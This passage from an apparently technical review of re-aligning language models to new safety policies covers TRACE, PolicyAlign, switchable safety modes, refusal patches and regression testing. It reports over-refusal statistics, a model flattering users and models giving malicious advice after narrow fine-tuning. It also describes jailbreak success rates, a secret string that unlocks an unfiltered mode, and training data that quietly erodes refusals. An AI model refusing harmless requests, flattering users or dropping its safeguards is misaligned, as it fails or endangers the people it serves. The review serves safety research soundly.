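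Punishing both answers doesn't show the model a good one, so Sen Sharma and colleagues had a language model write a compliant answer for each of these pairs. Training then favours the new answer over the old one. Their tests used a sample of 20,000 pairs, and no human checked the new answers. A mistake by the model that sorts the pairs or writes the corrections goes straight into training, so a developer would want to check a sample of the sorted pairs and the corrections against its golden set.

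The researchers tested TRACE on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared it with full retraining on preference labels for the new policy, and with U2A, an unlearning method that only makes unwanted answers less likely. On PKU-SafeRLHF, human judges preferred TRACE to U2A in 81.8 per cent of comparisons and U2A to TRACE in 12.9 per cent. They preferred full retraining to TRACE in 68.2 per cent. The paper is inconsistent about which way the policy changed in this test. The judges were told to choose the answer that best followed the new policy, but elsewhere the researchers describe starting with a model trained on the new policy and trying to recover the old one. The ranking of the three methods is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

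The other tests give the same ranking on compliance, but they also show what the shortcut costs:

| Measure | Full retraining | TRACE | U2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the new policy, synthetic dataset | 100% (by definition) | 70.2% | 54.7% |
| Attacks that succeed by wrapping the request in a story | 11.3% | 27.3% | 24.6% |
| Attacks that succeed by telling the model not to refuse | 12.8% | 19.7% | 21.3% |
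| HellaSwag, a test of common sense (81.4% before the update) | 81.3% | 78.2% | 80.8% |

An agreement rate of 70 per cent is too low for a legally required rule. The story attack worked more than twice as often on the model retrained with TRACE as on the fully retrained model, and slightly more often than on the model retrained with the cruder U2A. The clearest loss of general ability was the drop on HellaSwag, while scores on school mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. Sen Sharma and colleagues did not report training time, so their results support a saving in labelling, but the saving in days is unknown.

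The method also requires the old preference data and a written version of the old policy. A company that adapts another developer's open model often has neither.

### Training a model to match itself

Old preference data helps little when a new rule concerns a subject the data doesn't cover. PolicyAlign, the method of Wu and colleagues, needs only the policy, a strong model to write requests that violate it, and the model the developer wants to change. A model usually behaves better with the policy in its prompt, so PolicyAlign trains it to behave that way when the policy isn't there.

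The method uses two copies of the same model. The teacher receives the policy C along with each request, and the student receives the request alone. Before training, both answer every candidate request, and the researchers calculate a sensitivity score:

s(x) = ℓ(yₛ | x) − ℓ(yₜ | x)

Here yₛ is the student's answer, yₜ is the teacher's, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the student assigns to an answer when it isn't given the policy. If the student's own answer averages −0.4 and the teacher's −2.1, the score is 1.7. The student is then much less likely to produce the policy-guided answer than its own, and training on this request would change it a lot. If the averages are −0.5 and −0.6, the score is only 0.1 and training would change little. The researchers rank the requests by score and keep the top ones.

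With this filter, Qwen2.5-7B withstood 87.6 per cent of the attacks in WildJailbreak, a collection built from tricks that real users have tried, compared with 74.1 per cent after the same amount of training on randomly chosen requests. But the filter's score measures only how much the policy changes an answer, so the filter can also keep requests on which the teacher badly misreads the policy.

In the training itself, the student writes an answer ŷ, and the teacher calculates its own probabilities for each next token along that same answer. Training minimises

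Σₜ KL(Pₛ(· | x, ŷ₍<t₎) ‖ Pₜ(· | x, C, ŷ₍<t₎))

where the sum runs over the positions t in the answer, ŷ₍<t₎ is the text before that position, and Pₛ and Pₜ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities. The student comes first in this formula, which makes it a reverse KL divergence. It penalises the student heavily for giving a high probability to a token that the teacher considers very unlikely.

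Suppose an answer to a harmful request can begin only with "Sure" or "I", as in "I can't help with that". The student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01. The divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.01) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.99), or about 2.09. After training lowers the student's probability for "Sure" to 0.05, the divergence is about 0.04.

The student writes the answers so that it trains on the situations it will meet in use. If it learned only from the teacher's answers, it would get no practice at recovering from its own bad openings.

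For general safety, Wu and colleagues took their policy from a risk-management profile for generative AI by NIST, the US standards institute, and lightly rewrote it as instructions. The table below includes the earlier figures for Qwen2.5-7B and figures for supervised fine-tuning and mathematics. The rate of unsafe answers is an average over two sets of plainly harmful requests and two sets of attacks.

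| Version | Unsafe answers | Harmless but alarming requests answered (XSTest) | MATH problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.5% | 94.4% | 53.4% |
| Policy in context | 19.3% | 85.2% | 54.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.0% | 81.6% | 40.4% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 54.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning on model-written safe answers made the model nearly as safe as PolicyAlign did, but it cut the model's mathematics score by about a quarter and made it refuse more harmless requests. PolicyAlign's main advantage is that it does less damage, though it still made the model refuse more often than before.

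The average for unsafe answers also combines test sets with very different improvements. The base model already refused nearly all the plainly harmful requests, so almost all the improvement came from the attacks. PolicyAlign cut the attacks' success rate from 62.3 to 12.4 per cent on WildJailbreak, and from 61.0 to 15.4 per cent on Fortress, a set of attacks about national security and public safety. At those reduced rates, an attacker with several tries would still often succeed.

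The researchers also trained versions of the model on professional codes for medicine, law and finance. In finance, the average harmfulness of answers to unsafe requests, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.29 to 2.21 on one test. The model still answered 99.3 per cent of harmless financial requests, compared with 85.6 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. In law, harmfulness fell from 3.94 to 2.08. These are big improvements from a policy text alone, but a developer would need to look at the answers before calling a model with a score above 2 compliant.

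Training took 50 steps for general safety and 100 for each profession, with 128 requests per step. On one A100, a data-centre chip first sold in 2020, it took about 10 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and 16 hours for a 14-billion-parameter model. A server with eight of these chips would train the smaller model in little more than an hour.

Reinforcement learning can also work directly from the written policy. Wu and colleagues tried this with a reward model that reads the policy, and got 7.5 per cent unsafe answers, 82.0 per cent on XSTest and 52.4 per cent on MATH. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a reward model that takes the policy as input and gives a graded score, so that training can distinguish a borderline answer from a severe violation. Its training data includes guidelines of varying strictness, which helps it apply policies it hasn't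 seen without further human labels. A developer could therefore change the policy and start the next reinforcement-learning run straight away.

### When the teacher is the weak point

This way of matching a model to itself is called self-distillation. The student can learn only what the teacher does, so, as Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, the student's safety is limited by that of the prompted model. If the model misunderstands the policy in its prompt, training will build the misunderstanding into the weights.

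A developer can check the teacher before training. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes the "teacher flip rate", the share of harmful requests for which adding a given text to the prompt changes the model's answer from unsafe to safe. The developer can use this rate to compare several wordings of a policy and train with the one that scores highest. To reduce over-refusal, the paper's method gives the teacher a different text for harmless requests that encourages it to help. The flip rate covers only harmful requests, so the developer has to measure over-refusal separately.

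A safety text can also make the teacher's answers short, cautious and much less varied. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports this effect in a teacher that had a set of safety principles in its prompt, and traces the student's decline to it. The paper's remedy is to fine-tune the teacher first on a mixture of answers guided by the principles and answers that preserve its normal range of expression. Wu and colleagues tested mostly refusals, harmfulness and exam questions, which would not have revealed a loss of variety that users might well notice.

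*EOPSA* (2026) identifies two more faults, both caused by training on every token of an answer. Once the student has started an unsafe answer, the teacher has to continue from that text, and its guidance on the later tokens becomes unreliable. The safety instructions also change the teacher's style, so much of the training teaches the student phrases unrelated to safety. *EOPSA* therefore trains on selected parts of the answer. The style problem probably affects PolicyAlign's sensitivity score too, since the student will assign low probability to an unfamiliar style even when the content is the same.

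### The other TRACE: repairing customers' models

In July 2026, Li, He and colleagues published *TRACE*, a different method with the same name. It addresses the case where a company lets customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. This training can remove the model's safety behaviour, especially if the data is harmful. Their method restores refusals that the model has lost, whereas the TRACE of Sen Sharma and colleagues teaches a new policy.

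The provider prepares one patch for each base model, before it has seen any customer's data. It does so by alternating two steps.

1. Damage the model. The provider trains the model on a batch of harmful examples and a batch of ordinary tasks, as a careless or malicious customer might.
2. Train the patch. The provider freezes the damaged model and trains a LoRA, a set of small added matrices, so that the model with the patch refuses harmful requests and still does the ordinary tasks.

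Each round damages the model further, so the patch has to work at many levels of damage. This series of damaged versions is the "trajectory" in the method's full name. After a customer finishes fine-tuning, the provider adds the patch to that customer's weights.

Li and colleagues tested the patch on versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B that had been fine-tuned on wholly or partly harmful data. The patch raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered safely from between 1 and 20 per cent to between 94 and 100 per cent. Accuracy on the customers' tasks stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the unpatched models'. On Llama, preparing the patch took 1,245 seconds (about 21 minutes) on a machine with eight H800 chips, and adding it to a customer's model took 0.41 seconds.

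The gradual damage was essential. A patch trained only on the undamaged model raised the rate of safe answers from about 10 to 16 per cent, and one trained only on the most damaged version had no benefit. The ordinary tasks were also essential. When the researchers left them out of either step, the model repeated the same few tokens and scored 24.7 per cent on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, about what guessing would give.

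A provider with thousands of fine-tuned customer models could use a similar patch to update all of them after a policy change. But Li and colleagues trained their patch with the same one-sentence refusal for every harmful request. They tested it on clear-cut cases and left borderline requests for later work. A patch for the mental-health rule would have to produce careful help as well as refusals, and nobody has shown that a reusable patch can do that.

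### One model, several policies

A developer that expects to need several policies can train them all into one model and choose between them later. Si, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, did this with Qwen3-8B in a single round of supervised fine-tuning. For each of about 11,000 English requests, the model wrote a safe and constructive answer, an unfiltered one and a flat refusal. During training, the system prompt contained a different random string for each kind of answer. After training, the server can select a behaviour by adding the matching string.

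The switch worked well in the two safe modes. The model gave constructive answers 95.8 per cent of the time in the first mode and refused 88.6 per cent in the refusal mode. In the unfiltered mode, which is for a developer's own attack tests, 67.8 per cent of answers were unsafe. This mode is itself a risk, because anyone who obtained the string and could put it in the system prompt would have a model without safeguards. When given an incorrect string, the model didn't enter the unfiltered mode and behaved fairly safely, though it scored lower than with the right string.

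Si and colleagues also trained one model on both a US-centred policy and Chinese regulatory requirements, with a different string for each policy. They scored an unsafe answer 0, a refusal 50 and a safe and helpful answer 100. The combined model averaged 97.5 on English tests and 95.1 on Chinese ones, almost the same as models trained on one policy alone.

The researchers reported average safety scores for each language, but a model that applied one cautious standard everywhere could also score well, so the scores don't show whether the model switches correctly where the policies conflict. Testing that would require asking the same question under both policies and checking that the answers differ as the policies require. The researchers used eight H800 chips but didn't report how long training took.

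A developer with a switchable model can change to a policy the model has already been trained on as fast as it can edit a system prompt. A policy nobody anticipated still needs a new training run. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) describes a more flexible design, in which the model reasons about which risk category a request belongs to and then responds as the developer has specified for that category. The developer can adjust one category, such as mental health, without changing the others.

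### Larger models, agents and repeated changes

Companies train their largest models from written rules, as deliberative alignment shows. But the recent studies of quick policy updates all used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the assistants of late 2026. A stronger model should make a better teacher because it understands the policy better. It may also gain less from retraining because it already follows a policy in its prompt more closely, as Wu and colleagues found with the larger of their two Qwen2.5 models.

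Computing time probably wouldn't make the cycle take weeks. If PolicyAlign's computing time grew in proportion to model size, a model 100 times as large as the 7-billion-parameter one would need about 1,000 chip-hours, or four hours on 256 A100s. This estimate is very rough because Wu and colleagues limited answers in training to 512 tokens, while current models often reason for many thousands, so the real computing time could be many times higher. Even then, a large developer could finish the run within days.

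A bigger gap is that Wu and colleagues didn't test agents. They had the OpenClaw rules in mind, but tested only single text requests with single answers. An agent can break a rule through a series of steps that each look harmless, such as opening a file, copying a password and logging in somewhere else. A method for agents would have to generate whole tasks from the policy and judge the agent's actions as well as its words.

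None of these studies changed a policy, retrained the model and then changed the policy again. One related result suggests that a safety update may weaken when the developer next trains the model for another purpose. Shang and colleagues took a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had received ordinary safety training and fine-tuned it on school mathematics. The success rate of attacks rose by 11.58 percentage points, compared with 5.00 points for a version that had also learned from a teacher model with safety material in its pre-training.

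The KL anchor of Sen Sharma and colleagues could also fail to prevent drift over repeated updates, because it ties each new model only to the version just before it. Ten small shifts in the same direction could add up to a large one without any single update looking unusual. A developer could avoid this by retraining the same well-tested version on the whole current policy each time, but would then have to repeat any other improvements made since that version. The studies don't compare the two approaches.

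## What new safety training can break

A language model has no separate compartment for each rule. The same weights produce its refusals, its mathematics and its tone, so a training step aimed at one kind of answer also shifts the others. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, explain part of this with gradients. A gradient has one number for each weight, which gives the rate at which a loss rises as that weight increases. Let g be the gradient of the loss on new safety examples and h the gradient of the loss on mathematics problems. A training step changes the weights by −η × g, where η is a small step size, and the mathematics loss then changes by approximately

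−η × (g · h)

where g · h multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. If g · h is positive, the step improves both. If it is negative, mathematics gets worse as safety improves. In a toy model with two weights, g = (3, 1) and h = (−1, 2), the product is −3 + 2 = −1, and every step raises the mathematics loss by η.

Poor training data and badly calibrated refusals also contribute to the damage, and Sun and colleagues don't claim that this interference explains all of it. A developer has to look for four kinds of damage: over-refusal, loss of general ability, loss of older safety behaviour, and unintended changes of character.

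### Over-refusal

Safety training data contains many requests with alarming words, each followed by a refusal. A model can fit these examples by learning to refuse whenever such words appear, without learning to judge what the user wants. It may then refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

XSTest, a widely used test, has 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 contrasting prompts that are unsafe. The over-refusal rate is the share of the harmless prompts that the model refuses. The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that refused nothing would have an over-refusal rate of zero.

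In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on refusals of harmful requests. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and how well they solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before and after | XSTest over-refusal, before and after | School mathematics solved, before and after |
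|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3% → 17.0% | 0.8% → 18.8% | 50.3% → 45.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.0% → 0.6% | 5.2% → 28.4% | 83.1% → 80.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% → 0.6% | 0.8% → 7.6% | 33.4% → 30.6% |

The Llama and Qwen models had only been pre-trained, so a released assistant may react differently. The training method also mattered. With direct preference optimisation, Llama's over-refusal rose only to 2.8 per cent, but Qwen's reached 34.8 per cent. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding too many safety examples made a model reject harmless queries.

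XSTest is now easy for many models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated. XSTest can still catch a crude regression, because a near-perfect score can fall, but it is a weak test of how models handle harder borderline requests. OR-Bench, a later and much larger collection, has a separate hard subset for these.

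Other successors cover a single field. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 models 141 biology research prompts, and separately asked each model 15 questions it should refuse, five times each. It argues that the refusal rate alone ranks models wrongly. A developer changing a rule about biology would learn more from a set like this than from a general test with a handful of biology questions.

### Loss of general ability

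Researchers call this loss the safety tax or alignment tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning. If J(θ) is the reasoning score of a model with weights θ, and θ₀ are the weights before safety training, the tax is

J(θ₀) − J(θ)

whenever this is positive, and zero otherwise. Applied to the school mathematics scores above, the same formula gives Llama a tax of about 4.6 points.

The damage to reasoning depends on where the training answers come from, as well as on interfering gradients. Developers often take safe answers from another model or from human writers, and training on them pulls the model away from its own way of reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes rewriting safety data to resemble the target model's own output. Compared with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, this improved average reasoning accuracy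 by 30.2 per cent on one safety dataset and 21.2 per cent on another. The more the data differed from the model's usual output, the more reasoning ability the model lost. This may be why PolicyAlign, which trains the model on its own answers, harmed mathematics so much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

Safety training does not always reduce a model's capabilities. When Yu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation on Qwen, its mathematics score rose from 83.1 to 86.8 per cent, but its over-refusal rate also rose, to 34.8 per cent. A developer who checked only the mathematics score would have thought the update a success. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, but not assuming that usefulness has to fall.

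### Loss of older safety behaviour

Later training on data that has nothing to do with safety can weaken refusals, as the result from Shang and colleagues suggested, and how much depends heavily on the data. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on harmless data. The model gave unsafe answers to 66.0 per cent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, but to only 6.2 per cent after fine-tuning to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

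In *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues identified one kind of harmless data that does particular damage. They reworded ordinary requests so that a model would tend to refuse them, and paired each with its original, harmless answer. A safety classifier flagged none of these examples. But training on them teaches the model to answer requests it would have refused, and the researchers suspected that it would then answer harmful requests too.

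The effect appeared in all three models tested. After training on 1,000 such examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.82 for harmfulness on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. On this scale, 1 means a clear refusal and 5 means explicit harmful help. The model scored 1.13 after training on ordinary harmless data and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. It refused everyday instructions about as often as before (3.5 per cent, compared with 3.0), so a check on normal use would not have revealed the change.

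The lesson spread only when the model had initially refused many of the training requests and no superficial pattern set those requests apart. When there was such a pattern, the model apparently learned an exception for it, and later failed to refuse only 5 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 69 per cent without the pattern. The model had initially refused a similar share of the training requests in both cases (94 per cent with the pattern and 91 per cent without). Wang and colleagues ran each condition only once, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

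To loosen a rule, a developer trains on pairs of this kind, each made up of a request the old model refuses and a helpful answer to it. The new mental-health rule from the earlier example would need many such pairs. If they all concern anxiety or low mood, the model may learn an exception for that subject. Loosening many unrelated rules at once could be riskier, because the simplest pattern the examples share is that the model should refuse less. Wang and colleagues didn't test real policy changes, and they chose their wording to provoke refusals, so an ordinary loosening probably does less damage. The developer should still test refusals on subjects the new rule doesn't cover.

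### Changes of character

Training favours any change in the weights that makes the examples more likely, and a broad change can fit them as well as a narrow one. Wang and colleagues connect their result with two findings from 2025. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws, and the models then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's traits from training data that seems unrelated to those traits. The second finding matters for re-alignment because models now write much of the training data. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users, is a commercial example of an unintended change.

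Narrow training can also cause more mundane problems, such as answers in the wrong format. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four open models on several tasks, including multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. Some of the models then answered open questions about dangerous subjects with single letters, which they had not been trained to do.

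Like a loss of variety, a more flattering or colder manner would not have shown up in the tests that Wu and colleagues used.

### Why a safety score needs an ability score

The single-letter answers also distorted the safety test's results. Vishnubhotla and colleagues put 1,840 harmful questions to each model and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to check the answers. It labelled many of the meaningless letters unsafe. Training Qwen3-8B on the science questions raised its accuracy on them from 86.4 to 91.0 per cent, but its apparent rate of harmful answers also rose, from 6.8 to 35.8 per cent. Much of that increase seems to come from answers the classifier couldn't assess properly.

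In June 2026 the researchers used such cases to argue that a safety score means little without a measure of ability. They recommended always reporting perplexity, which is high when text is incoherent, and choosing training settings based on the model's task performance before comparing safety.

Their results for SafeLoRA show how much that choice affects the accuracy a method seems to lose. SafeLoRA adjusts a fine-tuning update after training so that it lies closer to the directions in which the original safety training moved the weights. When the researchers chose the safest SafeLoRA version of Llama-3.1-8B, it solved 49.7 per cent of school mathematics problems, compared with 68.5 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. When they chose the most accurate version, it solved 67.8 per cent and still gave harmful answers only 3.2 per cent of the time, compared with 6.9 per cent after ordinary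 fine-tuning.

The choice of test questions can determine whether a model appears more or less safe after training. After ordinary training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than before on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. A developer who relies on a single safety test may release a model that has become less safe or reject a sound update.

### Rehearsal

Rehearsal mixes examples of old behaviour into the new training data, so training also has to keep the old answers likely. Companies rarely publish their original safety data, so Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, had each model write a substitute by making up safety-related requests and answering them. A guard model then picked out the unsafe answers, and the researchers replaced those with safe ones.

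They fine-tuned four open models on five tasks, with and without this material. When it made up a tenth of the training examples, Llama-3-8B's average rate of harmful answers was 0.58 per cent, compared with 6.28 per cent without it. Discarding the unsafe answers instead of correcting them left the rate at 4.99 per cent. Accuracy on the new tasks usually fell by less than one percentage point, though Mistral-7B lost about nine points on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

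Raising the share of rehearsal data from 10 to 30 per cent increased Llama-3's rate of harmful answers on one set of attacks from 0.86 to 8.07 per cent. Replacing the model's own examples with a public safety dataset raised its average rate of harmful answers to 31.6 per cent. The main results don't cover over-refusal, the side effect one would most expect from extra refusals in the training data.

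When the policy changes, some of the synthetic examples will follow the old rule, because the old model writes them. The developer has to remove or correct these examples before rehearsal, a problem Fang and colleagues didn't face.

### Penalties on drift

Another remedy adds a term to the loss that penalises moving away from the old model, as in the KL anchor of Sen Sharma and colleagues. Alssum and colleagues compared several other versions on the LLaMA2-7B model they had fine-tuned on school mathematics. The last column comes from a harder test, in which a tenth of the training data was harmful.

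| Method | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Mathematics solved | Harmless requests refused (harder test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 66.0% | 24.8% | 1.3% |
| Penalise changes to weights that matter for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% | not reported |
| Match the old model's internal state on the new data | 2.7% | 20.4% | 3.0% |
| Match the old model's outputs on stored safety prompts | 0.5% | 22.0% | 14.4% |

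Holding important weights in place gave little protection here, and when the new task was writing code, it cut the score from 20.7 to 8.5 per cent. Matching the old model's behaviour worked much better. Matching its outputs on stored prompts, which is partly a form of rehearsal, kept the model safest but made it refuse many more harmless requests. Matching its internal states caused little over-refusal but reduced mathematical performance more. It also failed when a fifth of the training data was harmful, and unsafe answers rose to 55.6 per cent. That failure matters more to a company that trains on customers' data than to one that controls its own training data.

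Penalizing differences from the old model also hinders the change the developer wants, because the old model still follows the old rule. The developer should therefore apply the penalty only to requests where the old answer is still right, as Sen Sharma and colleagues do.

### Restricting the update

A developer can also limit how training changes the weights. Sun and colleagues remove the part of each safety gradient that would affect chosen general abilities. In the two-weight example, this changes g from (3, 1) to (2.8, 1.4). Its product with h is now zero, so to a first approximation the mathematics loss stops rising, while the safety loss still falls 98 per cent as fast. On Qwen2.5-7B, trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation, the method raised the average gain across tests of safety and ability from 33.98 to 42.74 per cent. The developer has to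 keep recalculating the gradients for the chosen abilities, and the method protects only abilities the developer has data for.

Yu and colleagues instead confined safety training to a refusal circuit, a set of less than 1 per cent of the model's neurons that can produce refusals by itself. Llama-3-8B's over-refusal rate rose to only 1.6 per cent, compared with 18.8 per cent after unrestricted training, and the model complied with 5.7 per cent of HarmBench requests rather than 17.0 per cent. Compared with unrestricted training, Qwen also over-refused far less, but it complied with more harmful requests (6.9 per cent against 0.6 per cent).

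Two further results make the method less impressive. Llama complied with 64.5 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest before training, 62.0 per cent after training with this method, and 50.5 per cent after unrestricted training. The low over-refusal may therefore be partly due to the model learning less about refusing. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons also gave almost as little over-refusal on Llama, at 2.8 per cent, and slightly less on Qwen, so much of that benefit seems to come from changing few weights. Choosing the refusal neurons did help with safety. Over four runs, Llama complied with an average of 5.5 per cent of HarmBench requests, against 20.3 per cent with random neurons.

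When an update is meant to teach something other than safety, the developer can protect the parts of the model involved in refusal instead of training them. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) penalises changes along the internal directions associated with refusal. In a stress test with harmful training data, Llama-3.1-8B complied with at most 2 per cent of attacks, compared with about 70 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy on school mathematics was 67 per cent, compared with 76 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. This protection would probably hinder a developer trying to loosen a refusal rule, because that change affects refusal too.

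### Several updates in a row

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to write code, summarise German text and answer science questions, one task at a time, in all six possible orders. Without measures to preserve safety, both models ended up complying with more harmful requests than at the start, and how often they complied depended largely on which task came last. A good safety score after one update therefore doesn't guarantee a good score after the next.

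They then added the same 500 stored prompts, 350 harmful and 150 harmless, to each round of training and compared two ways of using them on three of the orders. Training on supplied answers to the prompts (rehearsal) left Mistral's harmful compliance 51.1 percentage points below the original model's, but raised refusals of difficult harmless prompts (over-refusal) by 53.4 points. Training Mistral to match the original model's outputs on the same prompts cut harmful compliance by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. Rehearsal can teach refusals that the original model lacked, whereas matching preserves the original's behaviour, including its faults. Scores on the three tasks stayed similar, so tests of ability alone would have missed the rise in over-refusal.

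Both remedies prevented the loss of refusals over three updates, though one took far more resources than the other. Matching every version to the original model also avoids the gradual drift that the KL anchor might allow. But the original model follows the original policy, so as the policy changes, more of its outputs would be the wrong target.

The case for restricting updates over a long sequence is weaker. Sun and colleagues tested their method on only two successive stages of safety training, with no change of policy between them. Yu and colleagues found that refusal circuits changed gradually during a single round of safety training, with the overlap between successive versions falling from 98 to 78 per cent. Separate searches of the same version found circuits that shared only 26 per cent of their parts. A developer would probably have to search again before each update. Protecting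 a single refusal direction may not be enough either. After rehearsal, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado searched again for the refusal direction in the retrained Llama model and cancelled it. The model still refused most of what it had refused before, so its refusals must also have depended on something else.

Research on how models learn new tasks is also an imperfect guide to how they learn new rules. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a policy change alters what counts as good behaviour, so the model has to give up some old behaviour and keep the rest. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that research on forgetting has focused on tasks, and Wu and colleagues leave successive policy versions to future work.

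The closest test of successive rule changes is *BabelSafe* (2026), which trained a safety classifier on its rules in two stages. The classifier then scored 0.97 out of 1 on basic queries under both the older and the newer rules. But it is given the relevant rules each time it labels something, so it has less to retain than an assistant whose rules are stored in its weights. None of these studies took an assistant through several policy changes, reversed one, and then retested every rule still in force.

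## Comparing the new version with the old one

After retraining, a developer has to find out what else has changed. Programmers do this for ordinary software with regression tests. They keep inputs with known correct outputs, run them all after every change to the code, and treat any failure as a sign of a bug. The method needs substantial changes to work for a language model.

### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

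A model can answer the same request differently each time, because it usually picks its tokens partly at random. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual comparison of Claude models, Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected a silent change in the service, but with so few attempts it could equally have been chance. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) put 2,000 questions to each version ten times, and counted a change only if the share of right answers changed by more than it usually varied between runs.

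Many requests also have more than one acceptable answer. A model can word a refusal to write malware in thousands of ways, so a test that compared the new text with the old would flag harmless differences. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a small frozen suite of core tasks and past failures whenever the model or the prompts change. The suite checks each new output for broken constraints, such as a weakened refusal or a new factual error, and ignores changes of wording.

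A policy change also makes some old answers wrong on purpose, such as a refusal to discuss anxiety once the new mental-health rule applies.

Individual answers also change so often that a developer can't treat every change as a bug, while an average over the whole suite hides too much. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) recommends testing slices, which are groups of related items such as abusive comments about politics. A slice fails if its score drops by more than a set amount. Slices can catch very specific regressions. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Haiku 3 kept all the small tests that programmers had written into the documentation of their Python code. Haiku 3.5 deleted every one, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. A general coding score could easily have missed this. Choosing the slices takes work, which *CASPER* (2026) tries to automate.

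### A suite in three parts

To separate deliberate changes from damage, the developer can divide the test items into three groups before testing the candidate. One group covers behaviour that should change, another covers behaviour that must not change, and the last holds borderline cases that need a human decision. For the new mental-health rule, the groups might include these invented requests:

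| Group | Request | Old model | Candidate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should change | Anxiety keeps me awake. What can I do? | Declines and recommends a professional | Should suggest a coping exercise and recommend a professional |
| Must not change | Can I stop taking my antidepressants? | Refers the user to the prescribing doctor | Should do the same |
| Must not change | Write me a program that steals passwords. | Refuses | Should refuse |
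| Needs a decision | I get panic attacks when I drive. What should I do during one? | Declines and recommends a professional | Policy experts must decide |

The new rule allows coping exercises, but closing your eyes and counting breaths is dangerous while driving. The experts might decide that the model should first tell the user to pull over. They would then add this to the policy as a worked example and move the request to the first group.

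For the group where behaviour should change, the developer measures how often the candidate follows the new rule. For the group where behaviour must not change, the developer looks for answers that have become worse. This group has to be by far the largest, because it covers everything else the model does, including ordinary tasks, older safety rules and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It should also include requests similar to those the new rule covers, like the question about antidepressants, because the change is most likely to affect these unintentionally.

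The developer should finalise the groups before seeing any results. Otherwise, staff under pressure to release the new version could decide afterwards that a regression was an intended change.

Some borderline cases will still turn up only in the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, scored 3.8 points lower than its predecessor on HealthBench, a test of answers about health. Its answers were about 45 per cent shorter. The score was already adjusted for length, but the shorter answers covered fewer of the details on the scoring list. Someone has to decide whether users lost useful advice or only padding.

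### Negative flips

A negative flip is a single test item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is

negative flips ÷ items the old model got right

Suppose that a developer tests both versions on 1,000 prompts. The old model gets 900 right and the new one 905.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
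| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

Of the 900 prompts, the new version gets 45 wrong that the old version got right, a negative flip rate of 5 per cent. It also gets 50 right that the old version got wrong, which are positive flips. The overall score shows only the net gain of five prompts, or about half a percentage point.

Some researchers divide by the whole suite, which gives 4.5 per cent here. The two figures can be much further apart when the old model is weak. If it had got only 100 prompts right and 50 of those had flipped, the flips would be 50 per cent of the prompts it got right but 5 per cent of the whole suite.

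After a policy change, the developer has to relabel the items before counting negative flips. Otherwise, every answer that correctly follows the new rule would count as one. The rate also treats all flips as equally serious, even though one set of working instructions for a bomb matters more than forty-five slightly worse poems, so someone should read the flipped answers.

### What updates have broken

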